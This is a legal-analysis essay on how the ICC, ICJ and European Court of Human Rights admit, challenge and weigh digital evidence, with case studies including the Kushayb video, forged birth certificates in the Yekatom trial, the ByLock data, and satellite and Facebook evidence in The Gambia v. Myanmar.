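American federal courts screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method is testable, has a known error rate, has been peer reviewed, and is generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. Gillett and Fan call this a four-part threshold test, though the Court described the inquiry as flexible.

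ICC judges can also refuse to hear an expert, for example if her evidence falls outside her field or would not help them. But they have no set list of questions about an expert's method, and they can admit the evidence and give it little weight.

The main argument for Daubert is fairness to the accused. In the English case *R v. Robb*, Lord Justice Bingham warned against making a defendant answer the opinions of "a quack, a charlatan or an enthusiastic amateur". Once such an opinion is in the record, the defence must spend time and money rebutting it, and the burden of proof may shift without anyone noticing. An early ruling would also tell both sides whether a new technique was good enough before they built a case on it.

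The ICC, however, has no jury to protect from a weak opinion, and a strict screen might exclude sound work in a young field. Geolocation is easy to test, because anyone can compare the landmarks again, but few analysts could state an error rate. Phone-records experts have more established standards to cite. In the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, the ICC's *Trial Hearing* (2024) for 29 February records that Mr Brown, the defence's expert, was asked whether his standard was his own or his profession's. He could cite guidance from the UK's forensic regulator.

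The ICC could ask the same questions without using them to screen out expert opinions. Experts would state their method's error rate, or say that nobody had measured it, and the judges would weigh their opinions accordingly. The error rate for geolocation would not be very difficult to measure. An organisation could give analysts 100 videos whose locations it already knew and count the mistakes. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because an analyst who is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right.

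## How is digital evidence challenged, and when does the challenge work?

A lawyer can reduce the weight of an expert's opinion by getting her to admit that nobody has measured her error rate. Lawyers can also attack the digital file itself by arguing that it is not authentic, that someone altered it in custody, that it is genuine but misleading, that investigators obtained it unlawfully, or that nobody can test it because the other side holds the underlying data. The burden of proof differs among these arguments, which partly explains why some succeed more often than others.

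### Who has to prove what

The ICC's 2021 Al Hassan decision put the burden of proof on the party offering an item when the other side contests it under Article 69(4). According to Hohler, the decision reverses the burden under Article 69(7), so a party that wants an item excluded because of how it was obtained must prove that it meets the criteria for exclusion. The decision covers only those two situations, so the rest of this table is inferred from the Rome Statute and from how judges have behaved.

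| Challenge | Who carries the burden at the ICC | What the defence needs in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The file is not authentic | The party offering it | A concrete reason to doubt this file |
| Someone altered it in custody | The party offering it | A gap in the log, a mismatched hash or a visible edit |
| It is genuine but misleading | The prosecutor, who must prove the charge | Evidence for another reasonable reading |
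| Investigators obtained it unlawfully | The party that wants it excluded | Proof of a violation and of its effect |
| Nobody outside can test it | No settled rule | A precise request for the missing data |

Challenging digital evidence is harder for the defence than the formal burden of proof suggests. The judges in Yekatom and Ngaïssona, for example, dismissed unsupported claims of tampering and presumed that call data records were reliable. A defence challenge that only demands proof will therefore usually fail.

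The burden of proof is hardest to carry when someone else holds the evidence of wrongdoing. Al Hassan wanted the judges to exclude statements he had given to ICC prosecutors while detained in Mali, where he said he had been tortured. Fair Trials' *The Prosecutor v. Al Hassan and the exclusion of evidence* argues that the case was an opportunity for the Court to insist on proper investigation of such claims. A prisoner rarely has records of his own treatment, but the ICC prosecutor doesn't control Malian prisons either. If the prosecutor bore the whole burden, a state could wreck a case by refusing to hand over its files. A fairer rule might require the accused to show credible signs of ill-treatment and then require the prosecutor to answer them.

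### Genuine files that mislead

The defence can often challenge digital evidence without alleging forgery. In *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence*, Karnavas and Al-Malt argue from the defence lawyer's side that the main issue is foundations, the preliminary evidence that an item is relevant, authentic and reliable. They want the party offering a video or a printed post to establish all three through one or more witnesses.

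Karnavas and Al-Malt use the example of eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app that records the location and time of a picture and encrypts the file so that nobody can edit it. The app's programme director has said there is a valid legal argument that the app itself is the witness. They respond with the saying "garbage in, garbage out". The app can show that a phone recorded a scene at a certain place and time, but not that the scene was what it seemed to be.

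In the clinic case, the 48-second video might be authentic and unaltered, but a longer version might show gunmen firing from the clinic's roof a minute before the fire. A medical building can lose its legal protection if fighters use it for attacks, so the missing footage could change the verdict. The defence would need some evidence of the gunmen, such as the longer clip or a neighbour's testimony, but would not have to prove they were there. The prosecutor would then have to remove the doubt.

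Requiring a witness for every item would exclude much genuine footage, and the Appeals Chamber's ruling in the Gbagbo case lets a party fill gaps in its proof later in the trial. Karnavas and Al-Malt partly accept this. They expect judges to admit the material anyway, and say the real dispute is over how much weight to give it. They also advise lawyers to object before a witness sees the item rather than wait for cross-examination.

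Karnavas and Al-Malt make a stronger point about anonymous sources, quoting a 2013 ICC decision. The pre-trial judges adjourned the hearing on whether to send Gbagbo to trial because they were unhappy with the evidence against him. The prosecution had relied on NGO reports and press articles that cited unnamed people. The judges said that the defence could not investigate such sources, and that they could hardly tell whether two anonymous accounts were independent or came from the same person.

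That reasoning applies fully to the caption on the clinic video, which is an anonymous person's claim about a town and a date. It applies less to the pictures, because anyone can compare a water tower with a satellite image without knowing who filmed the video. A defence lawyer should therefore attack the caption and any finding that depends on it.

In the case against Bemba and four others, the argument that screenshots of Facebook profiles were authentic partly because of their logo and layout probably came from the prosecution, not the trial chamber. Karnavas and Al-Malt say the chamber accepted this argument, but the document they cite is the prosecution's request to admit the screenshots, and according to Heinze the judges did not address the Facebook photographs in that case.

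### Evidence obtained unlawfully

Article 69(7) obliges judges to exclude some evidence, whereas Article 69(4) only allows them to. They begin by asking whether someone obtained the item by violating the Rome Statute or internationally recognised human rights. If so, they must exclude it in either of two situations:

- The violation casts substantial doubt on the reliability of the evidence.
- Admitting it would be "antithetical to" the integrity of the proceedings, meaning the fairness of the trial, and would seriously damage it.

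A confession under torture could meet both conditions, because people in pain say whatever will stop it. Copying a file illegally, however, does not make it less reliable. A phone company's records contain the same numbers whether investigators had a court order or stole the disk. Challenges to digital evidence will therefore usually depend on the damage to the trial, which is harder to show. In the Lubanga case, ICC judges found in 2007 that a search by the Congolese authorities had violated the right to privacy, but they still admitted the seized documents.

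#### The video of "Kushayb"

The ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of video* (2023) shows how a challenge can fail before judges consider either condition. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman was on trial for crimes in Darfur, Sudan, in 2003 and 2004. The arrest warrant said he was also known as Ali Kushayb, which he denied. The prosecution had a video in which he gave his full name and said his nickname was "Kushayb".

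*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza* (2023), by one of the appeal judges, describes in detail how the prosecution got the video. On 27 December 2019 an investigator told an intermediary by phone that the prosecution needed proof. The intermediary, who claimed to be in touch with the suspect, said that people close to the suspect were preparing a video. The investigator later accepted that he might have encouraged the idea. On the day of the call, the intermediary sent photographs of two certificates bearing the suspect's name and picture. The investigator followed up twice, and the video arrived on 20 March 2020.

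Article 55(2) requires prosecutors to inform a suspect of his rights before they question him, including the rights to stay silent and to have a lawyer. Nobody had done this before the filming, so the defence argued that the video was obtained by violating the article.

The trial judges disagreed, finding that the idea for the video came from the intermediary and that he was not acting for the prosecution. They held that Article 55(2) applies when someone questions a suspect directly about the alleged crimes. Since they saw no violation, they did not consider whether the video was unreliable or would damage the trial. But they criticised the investigators for poor training, weak supervision and inadequate records of conversations, and could not rule out that other calls were missing from the log. In June 2023, a majority of the appeal judges rejected the appeal, which concerned only the video.

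Ibáñez Carranza objected that prosecutors could avoid Article 55(2) by asking questions through someone else. She also thought identity was part of the charges, since the prosecution had to prove that the two names belonged to one man. Her best evidence was an audio file in which the intermediary asked someone to film the suspect saying that he was Ali Kushayb. The investigator agreed that this request partly reflected their conversation with the intermediary. Ibáñez Carranza would have sent the case back for the trial judges to apply Article 69(7).

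The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Prosecution response to the Defence appeal* (2023) argued that police in England, the United States and Canada may ask who someone is without first reading them their rights. It added that Abd-Al-Rahman seemed to have given his nickname freely, and that the defence had never questioned the video's reliability.

Ibáñez Carranza is more convincing about intermediaries, because a rule that covers only direct contact is easy to evade. The video might still have been admitted under a proper application of Article 69(7), since the defence had not disputed its reliability and the prosecution wanted it partly to arrange a surrender. The judges convicted Abd-Al-Rahman in October 2025. It is discouraging for defence lawyers that the investigators' bad record-keeping made no difference to admissibility, even though the judges plainly disliked it.

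### Forged birth certificates

In the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, the defence made both a sweeping accusation and a set of precise ones about the same evidence, which allows a rare comparison. Count 29 charged Yekatom with recruiting children under 15 and using them in the fighting. According to Heinze, the defence asked the judges to exclude evidence on this count under Article 69(7), alleging a "deliberate and concerted effort to present false evidence" involving prosecution witnesses, intermediaries and supposed former child soldiers. It also accused the prosecutors of wilful blindness, meaning they had ignored obvious signs of fraud.

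The judges refused. They saw no general duty to investigate fraud, and noted that the defence had pieced together the alleged conspiracy only during the trial. They held that a prosecutor may not rely on evidence he actually knows to be fabricated, but that wilful blindness is not enough. They also found no causal link between any failure by the prosecutors and the way the prosecution had obtained the evidence. Heinze thinks indifference to fabrication should be enough for exclusion, but he agrees that the missing causal link decided the matter.

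In the judgment, the judges accepted the same doubts about the evidence. They examined forged or overwritten birth certificates, extracts from the civil registry and conflicting testimony from relatives, and found the documents on the ages of four alleged child soldiers "inauthentic and unreliable". The recruitment stories also contained impossible dates, including for events that supposedly involved commanders who were already dead. The judges refused to rely on the four for any finding and acquitted Yekatom on the count.

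The defence won the second argument, against the charge itself, largely because it had less to prove. It needed only to leave a reasonable doubt about whether the children existed as described and were under 15, whereas to have the evidence excluded it had to show what the prosecutors knew and that their failures had produced the false evidence.

Precise defects are also easier for judges to use. Judges can see an overwritten birth date for themselves and work out which findings to drop. To accept a claim of a general conspiracy, they would have to distrust evidence with no visible fault. The certificates were paper, but digital evidence can have the same sort of defect, for example when a message is dated before its account existed or a photo comes from a phone model not yet on sale.

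Proving a specific defect in one piece of evidence can also weaken other evidence. The judges became more sceptical of lists from a programme that demobilised child soldiers, and of age estimates by NGO staff, because these depended on the same paperwork. Heinze thinks even the failed accusation of conspiracy may have made the judges more careful in comparing witnesses' accounts. Even precise proof did not persuade Judge Chung, who dissented and considered the inconsistencies minor.

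### Data the defence never saw

A lawyer can't identify defects in data she has never seen. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, its highest formation, dealt with this problem in September 2023 in Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye. Turkish courts had convicted Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, their description of the movement led by the cleric Fethullah Gülen, which Türkiye blames for the attempted coup of 2016. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the courts believed only the movement used.

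The Turkish intelligence service obtained the data from ByLock's server. Yalçınkaya's defence received reports drawn from the data, but not the raw data concerning him. The Turkish courts did not explain why he could not have it, and did not answer his request for an independent expert to examine it.

The Grand Chamber accepted that an accused person may not always have a right to raw data, because a state may have good reasons to keep some of it secret. But it objected that the Turkish courts gave no reasons and did nothing to make up for the disadvantage. They could, for example, have ordered an independent check or let him comment on the decrypted material. His doubts about the data's integrity were also reasonable, because the intelligence service had held it for months before passing it to prosecutors. The judges found by 16 votes to one that the trial had been unfair, and by a narrower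 majority that the Turkish courts had stretched the offence by treating use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership.

The raw data mattered because, as Turkish prosecutors announced in December 2017, other apps had sent more than 11,000 phone users to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. A list of users would look the same whether someone had chatted on ByLock for a year or had only opened a prayer-time app that contacted its server. Only the underlying records, such as log-ins and messages, could help tell the two apart.

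The judgment does not bind the ICC, but Article 21(3) of the Rome Statute requires ICC judges to apply their law consistently with internationally recognised human rights, and they cite the European court. A defence team at the ICC could therefore argue that judges must either order disclosure of the raw data behind a decisive digital exhibit or explain the refusal and arrange another way to test it.

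### Unequal resources

Even full access to the data does little for a team that can't analyse it. Equality of arms is the principle that neither side should be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. De Arcos Tejerizo (2023), in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, argues that digital material may widen the gap between prosecution and defence because obtaining and assessing it takes so much expertise. Karnavas and Al-Malt point out that the ICC prosecutor has a specialist cyber unit, while almost every accused person depends on the Court to pay for a defence. They doubt that this money will cover qualified forensic experts.

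The best reply is that the prosecution and the defence have different jobs. The prosecutor must prove the whole case, investigate evidence of innocence as seriously as evidence of guilt, and disclose what might help the accused. The defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, and its client can tell it privately where to look. The system can also work, as in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, where the two defence teams called 56 witnesses to the prosecution's 114 and the challenge to the birth certificates succeeded.

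That reply is now weaker, however. In the same trial, the judges held that the prosecutor's duty to look for evidence of innocence applied only during the investigation, a view that Heinze calls controversial. A diligent lawyer can also spot a flaw in a birth certificate, whereas finding an altered timestamp in a phone company's export may take a specialist. Disclosure therefore does little for digital evidence unless the Court also pays for someone to examine it.

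### Can the defence see how judges decided?

In the judgment, the judges assessed the evidence holistically, weighing each item in light of all the others. Heinze warns that this can become an "evidentiary black box", in which findings on authenticity, reliability and probative value merge. The defence then keeps its right to dispute the evidence but can't exercise that right in practice, because it can't tell which finding to attack.

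The child-soldier findings answer part of this criticism well. A single overwritten certificate might have looked like a clerk's mistake, but the judges explained, in enough detail for an outsider to follow, why it was damning alongside the family testimony and the dead commanders. However, Judge Chung also looked at the evidence in context and reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the method leaves a lot to individual judgement.

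Heinze's criticism is stronger for the large digital collections, which the judges accepted mainly because of how the authorities had obtained them. Judges could weigh all the evidence together and still state separately, for each digital item that matters to a conviction, whether it is authentic, whether anyone has changed it and how much it proves. The parties could then appeal against specific findings.

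### What 756 transcripts show

Judgments show little about how often parties use digital evidence in the courtroom. In *How is Digital Evidence Used in the International Criminal Court?*, Lecorps, Naili and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by counting keywords in 756 hearing transcripts from three ICC cases (Gbagbo and Blé Goudé, Al Hassan, and Yekatom and Ngaïssona). The keywords for digital evidence included "video", "footage", "Facebook" and "WhatsApp", and those for witness evidence were "witness", "testimony" and "testimonial".

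| | Mentions digital evidence | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions witness evidence | 81% | 17.4% |
| Doesn't mention it | 0% | 1.6% |

Witness evidence was mentioned in 98.4% of the transcripts, including every transcript that mentioned digital evidence. Lecorps and colleagues suggest that parties may use digital evidence mainly to corroborate witnesses. That would fit the Yekatom and Ngaïssona judges' view that a Facebook message proves little without someone who can explain it.

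The finding can't show whether a particular video needed a witness to support it. The word "witness" appears about 81 times in an average transcript, and even a judge's "Good morning, Mr Witness" counts. Only 12 of the 756 transcripts contained none of the witness keywords, and these may have been short procedural hearings.

In the Al Hassan trial, prosecutors used about 19 digital keywords for every 100 witness keywords during their part of the case, while the defence used about five during its own. In the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, the figures were almost equal, at about 34 and 33. The defence in that trial mentioned Facebook 459 times and the prosecution only 86 times. This may reflect the defence's attacks on the Facebook material, but a word count doesn't show whether a mention was an attack or a quotation.

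The keyword lists also leave out some digital evidence, such as satellite images and GPS data, and include "broadcast", which can refer to an ordinary radio programme. About 12% of the transcript pages were blank because the hearings were private, often to protect witnesses, so the count for witness evidence is probably too low. All three cases concern events between 2010 and 2014, in countries where fewer than 4% of people used the internet. Digital evidence is likely to be far more prominent in any trial over the war in Ukraine.

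## How do courts that judge states weigh digital evidence?

The trials behind those transcripts were about what particular men had done, whereas the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) decide whether a state has broken its obligations. This changes how useful a video can be. In the clinic case, an ICC prosecutor would have to prove that the accused lit the fire, ordered it or was otherwise responsible for it. A claimant suing the accused's state would need to prove that the men in the video were its soldiers, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The badges and vehicle markings might be enough to prove that, even though they could not identify any one man.

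Courts that judge states also treat silence differently from criminal courts. Article 67 of the Rome Statute forbids ICC judges to hold an accused person's silence against him, but a state has no such right. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to help the ECtHR establish the facts, and Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute allows the Court to ask a state for documents and take formal note of a refusal. The difference makes sense because a state usually holds the military orders, maps and logs that would settle the dispute.

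Intent is harder to prove against a state than against an accused commander, who may have revealed his intentions in a message. A state acts through thousands of people, so judges normally have to infer its intent from a pattern of conduct. The ICJ also has no investigators, so it depends on what the two states submit and often on third-party fact-finding (findings by a body outside the case).

### A genocide case with no earlier criminal trial

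The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in western Myanmar. In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked police and army posts there, and Myanmar's military began what it called clearance operations. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

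On 19 November 2026 the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before held a state directly responsible for that crime (Becker and Trapp, *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, 2026). In 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case, it held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica.

In 2007, the judges of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could rely on the findings of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had already tried some of the perpetrators and heard witnesses under cross-examination. Adnan (2026), in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, written after the January 2026 hearings, pointed out that no international tribunal had made such findings about Myanmar. The judges therefore had to decide for themselves how far to trust UN investigators, satellite images and Facebook data. They devoted 54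 paragraphs of their judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) to questions of proof before turning to the events.

### How much weight did the UN investigators get?

Two UN bodies had investigated the violence, and Myanmar let neither into the country. The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar interviewed 875 victims and eyewitnesses and published its main findings in 2018. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) took over the Mission's material and prepares evidence for use in criminal trials.

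| | Fact-Finding Mission | IIMM |
|---|---|---|
| Year the UN Human Rights Council created it | 2017 | 2018 |
| Main task | Establish the facts and report on them | Collect and preserve evidence for prosecutors |
| Standard of proof it worked to | Reasonable grounds to believe | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Weight at the ICJ | Credible, with some caution | Considerable |

The last two rows follow international lawyer Marko Milanovic's account in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The judges thought the mission's lower standard called for some caution, but they found its methods rigorous and considered it more credible on the whole than similar sources they had relied on in earlier cases.

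Myanmar argued that the judges could not rely on the mission's findings at all, because the mission had used a lower standard of proof. Adnan calls this argument rhetorically powerful but unstable, since the Court applies its own standard to whatever evidence it receives. The argument also treats everything in a report alike. When the mission reported that a village had burned, it was describing images and testimony, which judges can check and hold to their own standard. The lower standard mattered far more when the mission drew conclusions about the generals' intent, because "reasonable grounds" leaves room for other explanations and a finding of genocide does not.

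#### Myanmar's four-part test

According to Adnan, Myanmar's lawyers argued that a UN or NGO label gives a report no weight in itself. They said judges should consider the report's source, method and quality, and whether its authors had access to the places and people they wrote about.

The first three parts already appeared in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), where the International Court of Justice said that the value of a report depends on its source, the process that produced it and its quality or character. The judges gave considerable authority to the UN Secretary-General's report on the fall of Srebrenica, partly because it drew on many sources and its author was independent. The Gambia asked the Court to treat the mission's report the same way.

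The new consideration was access, but the Court gave weight to both bodies even though neither had worked inside Myanmar. This is the better result, because a strict access test would let a state discredit an investigation by closing its border. Milanovic finds nothing very novel in how the Court weighed the two bodies, which suggests that it applied its older criteria.

Access to the scene still affects the quality of a finding. Refugees in Bangladesh could describe what soldiers did to them, but investigators could not examine bodies, collect cartridges or interview the soldiers' neighbours. Sensible judges would therefore ask how the investigators made up for these gaps, for example by comparing accounts from refugees in different camps with satellite images.

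Eleven states had intervened in the case, and some argued that UN reports are especially credible because they come from a "disinterested witness". Intervening states may discuss how to interpret the Convention but not the facts. Adnan worries that they can still influence what counts as adequate proof of intent, because law and fact are hard to separate on that question.

#### What the IIMM supplied

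The IIMM gave The Gambia and Myanmar the same material: nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, notes of two meetings with military defectors, and an affidavit by its head, Nicholas Koumjian (IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ*, 2026). A later web page, IIMM's *ICJ*, says the judges gave considerable weight to the witness statements and to six analytical reports because of the IIMM's demanding method. The IIMM has an interest in presenting the judgment this way, but Milanovic also reports that its work received considerable weight.

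Myanmar objected that 40 statements were too few, and that having so few also cast doubt on the earlier reports. The IIMM says it shared a small but representative part of its collection. Outsiders cannot check this, because the IIMM does not allow unrestricted access. It is somewhat reassuring that both sides relied extensively on the material, and that one of the nine reports covered ARSA's possession and use of weapons, which was useful to Myanmar's account of a counter-terrorism operation.

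The IIMM also hid the identities of some witnesses. ICC judges objected to anonymous sources in the Gbagbo case, partly because they could not tell whether two unnamed accounts came from the same person. The IIMM's investigators, by contrast, knew who the witnesses were, had their informed consent and could rule out duplicates. Myanmar could not question most of these witnesses, and its lawyers urged scepticism about prepared and anonymous testimony. But the Court did hear directly from three witnesses and an expert called by The Gambia, and from one witness called by Myanmar.

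NGO reports were more exposed to challenge. Courthouse News quotes Christopher Staker, who led Myanmar's legal team, warning that judges could not assume that an NGO report supported the fact for which a party cited it. NGOs also often quote one another, so five reports with the same death toll may depend on one estimate.

### The military's Facebook network

In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to Myanmar's military, including those of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, who now leads the country. Some were openly military, while others looked like ordinary celebrity or entertainment pages and spread hostile material about the Rohingya without revealing who ran them. The public could no longer see them, but Facebook had kept copies.

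The Gambia tried to get them through a US court. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code allows federal judges to order someone in the United States to produce evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. The Gambia applied in June 2020 for the removed content and for documents from Facebook's own investigation, which might explain how the company had linked the pages to the military.

Facebook argued that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, barred it from handing over users' communications to a state seeking evidence for a genocide case. In September 2021 a magistrate judge in Washington ordered disclosure, reasoning that the Act did not protect content that Facebook had permanently taken down. That December a district judge set the order aside because he thought the Act still applied.

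Getting the data through the UN worked better. Facebook had begun giving the IIMM data from the removed pages in 2020, and the IIMM used it to write one of the reports it shared with both sides. The IIMM analysed 43 pages that had seemed unconnected and found that they shared creators, administrators and editors, and had often posted from internet addresses that the military also used. Between July and December 2017, these pages carried more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech.

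An outsider who saved the public posts in 2017 could have shown what they said, but only someone with Facebook's internal records could have shown that the same people ran a celebrity page and an army page. An IP address was weak evidence in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, where the prosecution had to prove who wrote a message. It is much stronger evidence that the military ran a network, because that claim doesn't require identifying which officer was posting.

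The Gambia had an affidavit from a senior executive of Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to a human rights investigator interviewed by TRT World. An affidavit like this is better than the official route the judges relied on in the Yekatom and Ngaïssona trial, because someone who knows the systems takes responsibility for explaining them.

The IIMM's list of what it shared includes neither the raw posts nor the account data. Yüksel Yalçınkaya's lawyers had a similar problem with the ByLock data. Myanmar was at less of a disadvantage, because it could ask its own officers whether they had run the pages and could look for its own records. Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, had no such means of checking what an intelligence service said about him.

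The ICJ judges discussed the network as part of the background and later listed anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors relevant to genocidal intent. A post calling the Rohingya invaders is evidence of hostility even if nothing in it is true, so the usual concern about false posts hardly applies.

Despite the hate speech, the judges found by 14 votes to one that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. The Convention covers only "direct and public" incitement, and a post can dehumanise a group without urging anyone to kill its members.

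### Satellite images of burned villages

The mission reported in 2018 that at least 392 villages in northern Rakhine, about 40% of all settlements there, had been partly or wholly destroyed. Analysts had counted about 37,700 destroyed structures in satellite images. The ICJ accepted a figure of about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide based on the judgment and the joint dissent.

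The images could also show which villages had survived. The mission found that soldiers had left Rakhine Buddhist settlements intact beside burned Rohingya ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that an area has five Rohingya and five Rakhine hamlets, and exactly five burn. If the five were burned at random, the chance that all of them would be Rohingya is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five hamlets from ten. If the pattern recurs in several areas, chance is no longer a serious explanation.

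Even if the pattern of burning was not due to chance, a counter-insurgency campaign could explain it, because ARSA recruited among the Rohingya and fighting would also have been concentrated in their villages. The dates of the images help test this explanation. The government said that its clearance operations ended on 5 September 2017, but the mission found that many villages burned after that.

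Later images showed bulldozers at work. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2018 that the authorities had cleared at least 55 villages since late 2017. The IIMM's report on land and property covered the destruction and dispossession. The judges also considered how new infrastructure had replaced the villages. They treated the burning and razing, together with the organised resettlement of other communities on the land, as a sign that Myanmar had targeted the Rohingya.

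This was a strong use of satellite evidence, because two images of the same field, one with houses and one with a new base, need little expert interpretation. The images couldn't show who had lit a given fire, but a court judging a state needed less proof of that than the ICC would. Witnesses placed soldiers in the villages, and only the authorities could have organised or allowed the later public construction.

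### When a state withholds or destroys evidence

Clearing a burned village removes evidence. On 27 January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers accused Myanmar of deliberately destroying evidence to hide the scale of the killing, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). They said the mission's estimate of 10,000 deaths was conservative and the true figure might be more than twice as high.

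In older cases, the ICJ was cautious about missing evidence. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that when a state has exclusive control of the territory, its opponent must have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". But the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. When Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events already showed.

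In the 2007 case, the Yugoslavia tribunal had the full minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, which Serbia had handed over on condition that parts stayed confidential. Bosnia and the ICJ had only the public version, with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the ICJ to demand the full text, but the judges declined, noting that Bosnia already had extensive material from the tribunal. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh had good reason to criticise the refusal in his dissent, because the judges decided the case without knowing what the hidden passages contained.

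When evidence is missing, a court may refuse to count the gap against the claimant, so Myanmar can't object that nobody examined the sites it had closed. The court may also accept more circumstantial evidence, as in Corfu Channel. The strongest response is an adverse inference, where the court concludes that the missing evidence would have hurt the case of the state that withheld it.

An adverse inference does little to prove genocidal intent, because a government that hides its military records may be hiding either genocide or war crimes that fall short of it. The inference is more useful for proving narrower facts, such as whether a particular battalion was in a village on a certain day.

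The judges in The Gambia v. Myanmar discussed Myanmar's non-cooperation when considering how much weight to give the evidence, but they did not use it to adopt a higher death toll. They found that the evidence supported the estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, far below the figure The Gambia's lawyers had suggested was possible.

#### The breach of the order to preserve evidence

On 23 January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to take effective measures to prevent the destruction of evidence and ensure its preservation. In November 2026 it found that Myanmar had violated this order. This finding is separate from the finding of genocide, and the judges made it near the end of the judgment, after they had decided the question of intent.

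The order could not cover the bulldozing of 2017 and 2018, because the court did not issue it until 2020. A state that must "ensure" preservation has to give instructions, secure sites and keep records, so it can be in breach even if it destroys nothing itself. A state sued over soldiers' phone videos would presumably have to stop its army from wiping the phones.

The duty should remain important, because the Court left the amount of compensation to a later phase. Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and compensation. Families will need proof of what they owned, and satellite images from before August 2017 can help show that a house stood on a plot, but not who owned it. Myanmar's cooperation is doubtful, since a week after the judgment Min Aung Hlaing said his government would not comply with "inappropriate" aspects of it, according to *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate'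 parts of genocide ruling* (2026).

### The six dissenters

Six judges dissented jointly. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, so their disagreement was mainly about intent, not about whether the villages had burned. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they thought an aim of forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the same conduct, so the evidence did not compel a finding of genocidal intent.

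All the judges started from the same test. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence but need not be the only intent. An army may want to drive out some members of a group and destroy the rest. The judges therefore had to decide whether Myanmar had wanted displacement instead of genocide or in addition to it.

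Satellite images do little to show whether the army wanted to kill the Rohingya or only to expel them. A burned and bulldozed village is about as likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio, to use the voice expert's term from the Al Hassan trial, is close to one. Other evidence has to distinguish the two aims, such as testimony that soldiers killed children or shot at people who were already running away. An army that only wanted to expel people would have less reason to shoot them as they left, though it might kill some to frighten the others.

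The majority considered that evidence and was "fully convinced" of genocidal intent. It accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". But the judges held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged, the imposition of measures intended to prevent births.

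Nine judges saw only one reasonable inference, while six colleagues saw others in the same evidence. The test does not require unanimity, although a literal reading might suggest it does. ICC judges also convict by majority under a similar rule, as they did in Al Hassan. The split is still a fair measure of how much judgement the test leaves to each judge. Klamberg wants a more explicit method, in which judges ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and then whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

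The Court kept its demand for "fully conclusive" proof, although Judge Charlesworth had invited it to reconsider. At the hearings, Philippe Sands argued for The Gambia that "fully convinced" is the ICJ's own standard and that judges should not import the criminal one. Myanmar replied that the two standards were comparable. Milanovic agrees with Myanmar, describing them as indistinguishable for all practical purposes in the Court's earlier genocide cases. The Gambia still won, so the stricter reading did not make genocide impossible to prove.

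The facts may have made this case easier to decide than future ones. Milanovic observes that most of the victims were already in the military's power when soldiers killed them, so the judges did not have to decide whether the attacks were lawful strikes in battle. He notes that in Gaza, by contrast, the fighting itself caused most of the deaths. Images of ruined buildings prove less there, because a lawful attack on fighters can leave the same ruins as an unlawful attack on a home.

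### Strasbourg and a missing defendant

Unlike Myanmar, which argued its case and called a witness, Russia did not take part in the merits stage of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia. It stopped participating in 2022, the year the Council of Europe expelled it. On 9 July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the ECtHR held Russia responsible for widespread human rights violations in Ukraine between May 2014 and September 2022, and for the destruction of flight MH17.

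Under Rule 44C of its Rules of Court, the ECtHR may draw appropriate inferences when a state withholds evidence or fails to take part effectively, but it must still satisfy itself from the available evidence that each claim is well founded. It has also found that Russia breached its duty to cooperate with the Court under Article 38 of the Convention.

Many of the claims concerned an administrative practice, which means a large number of similar violations that officials tolerated. Digital and open-source material is well suited to proving such claims. A single online report of a beating in an occupied town might not be enough to prove that beating, but hundreds of consistent accounts collected by different organisations can prove that beatings were routine.

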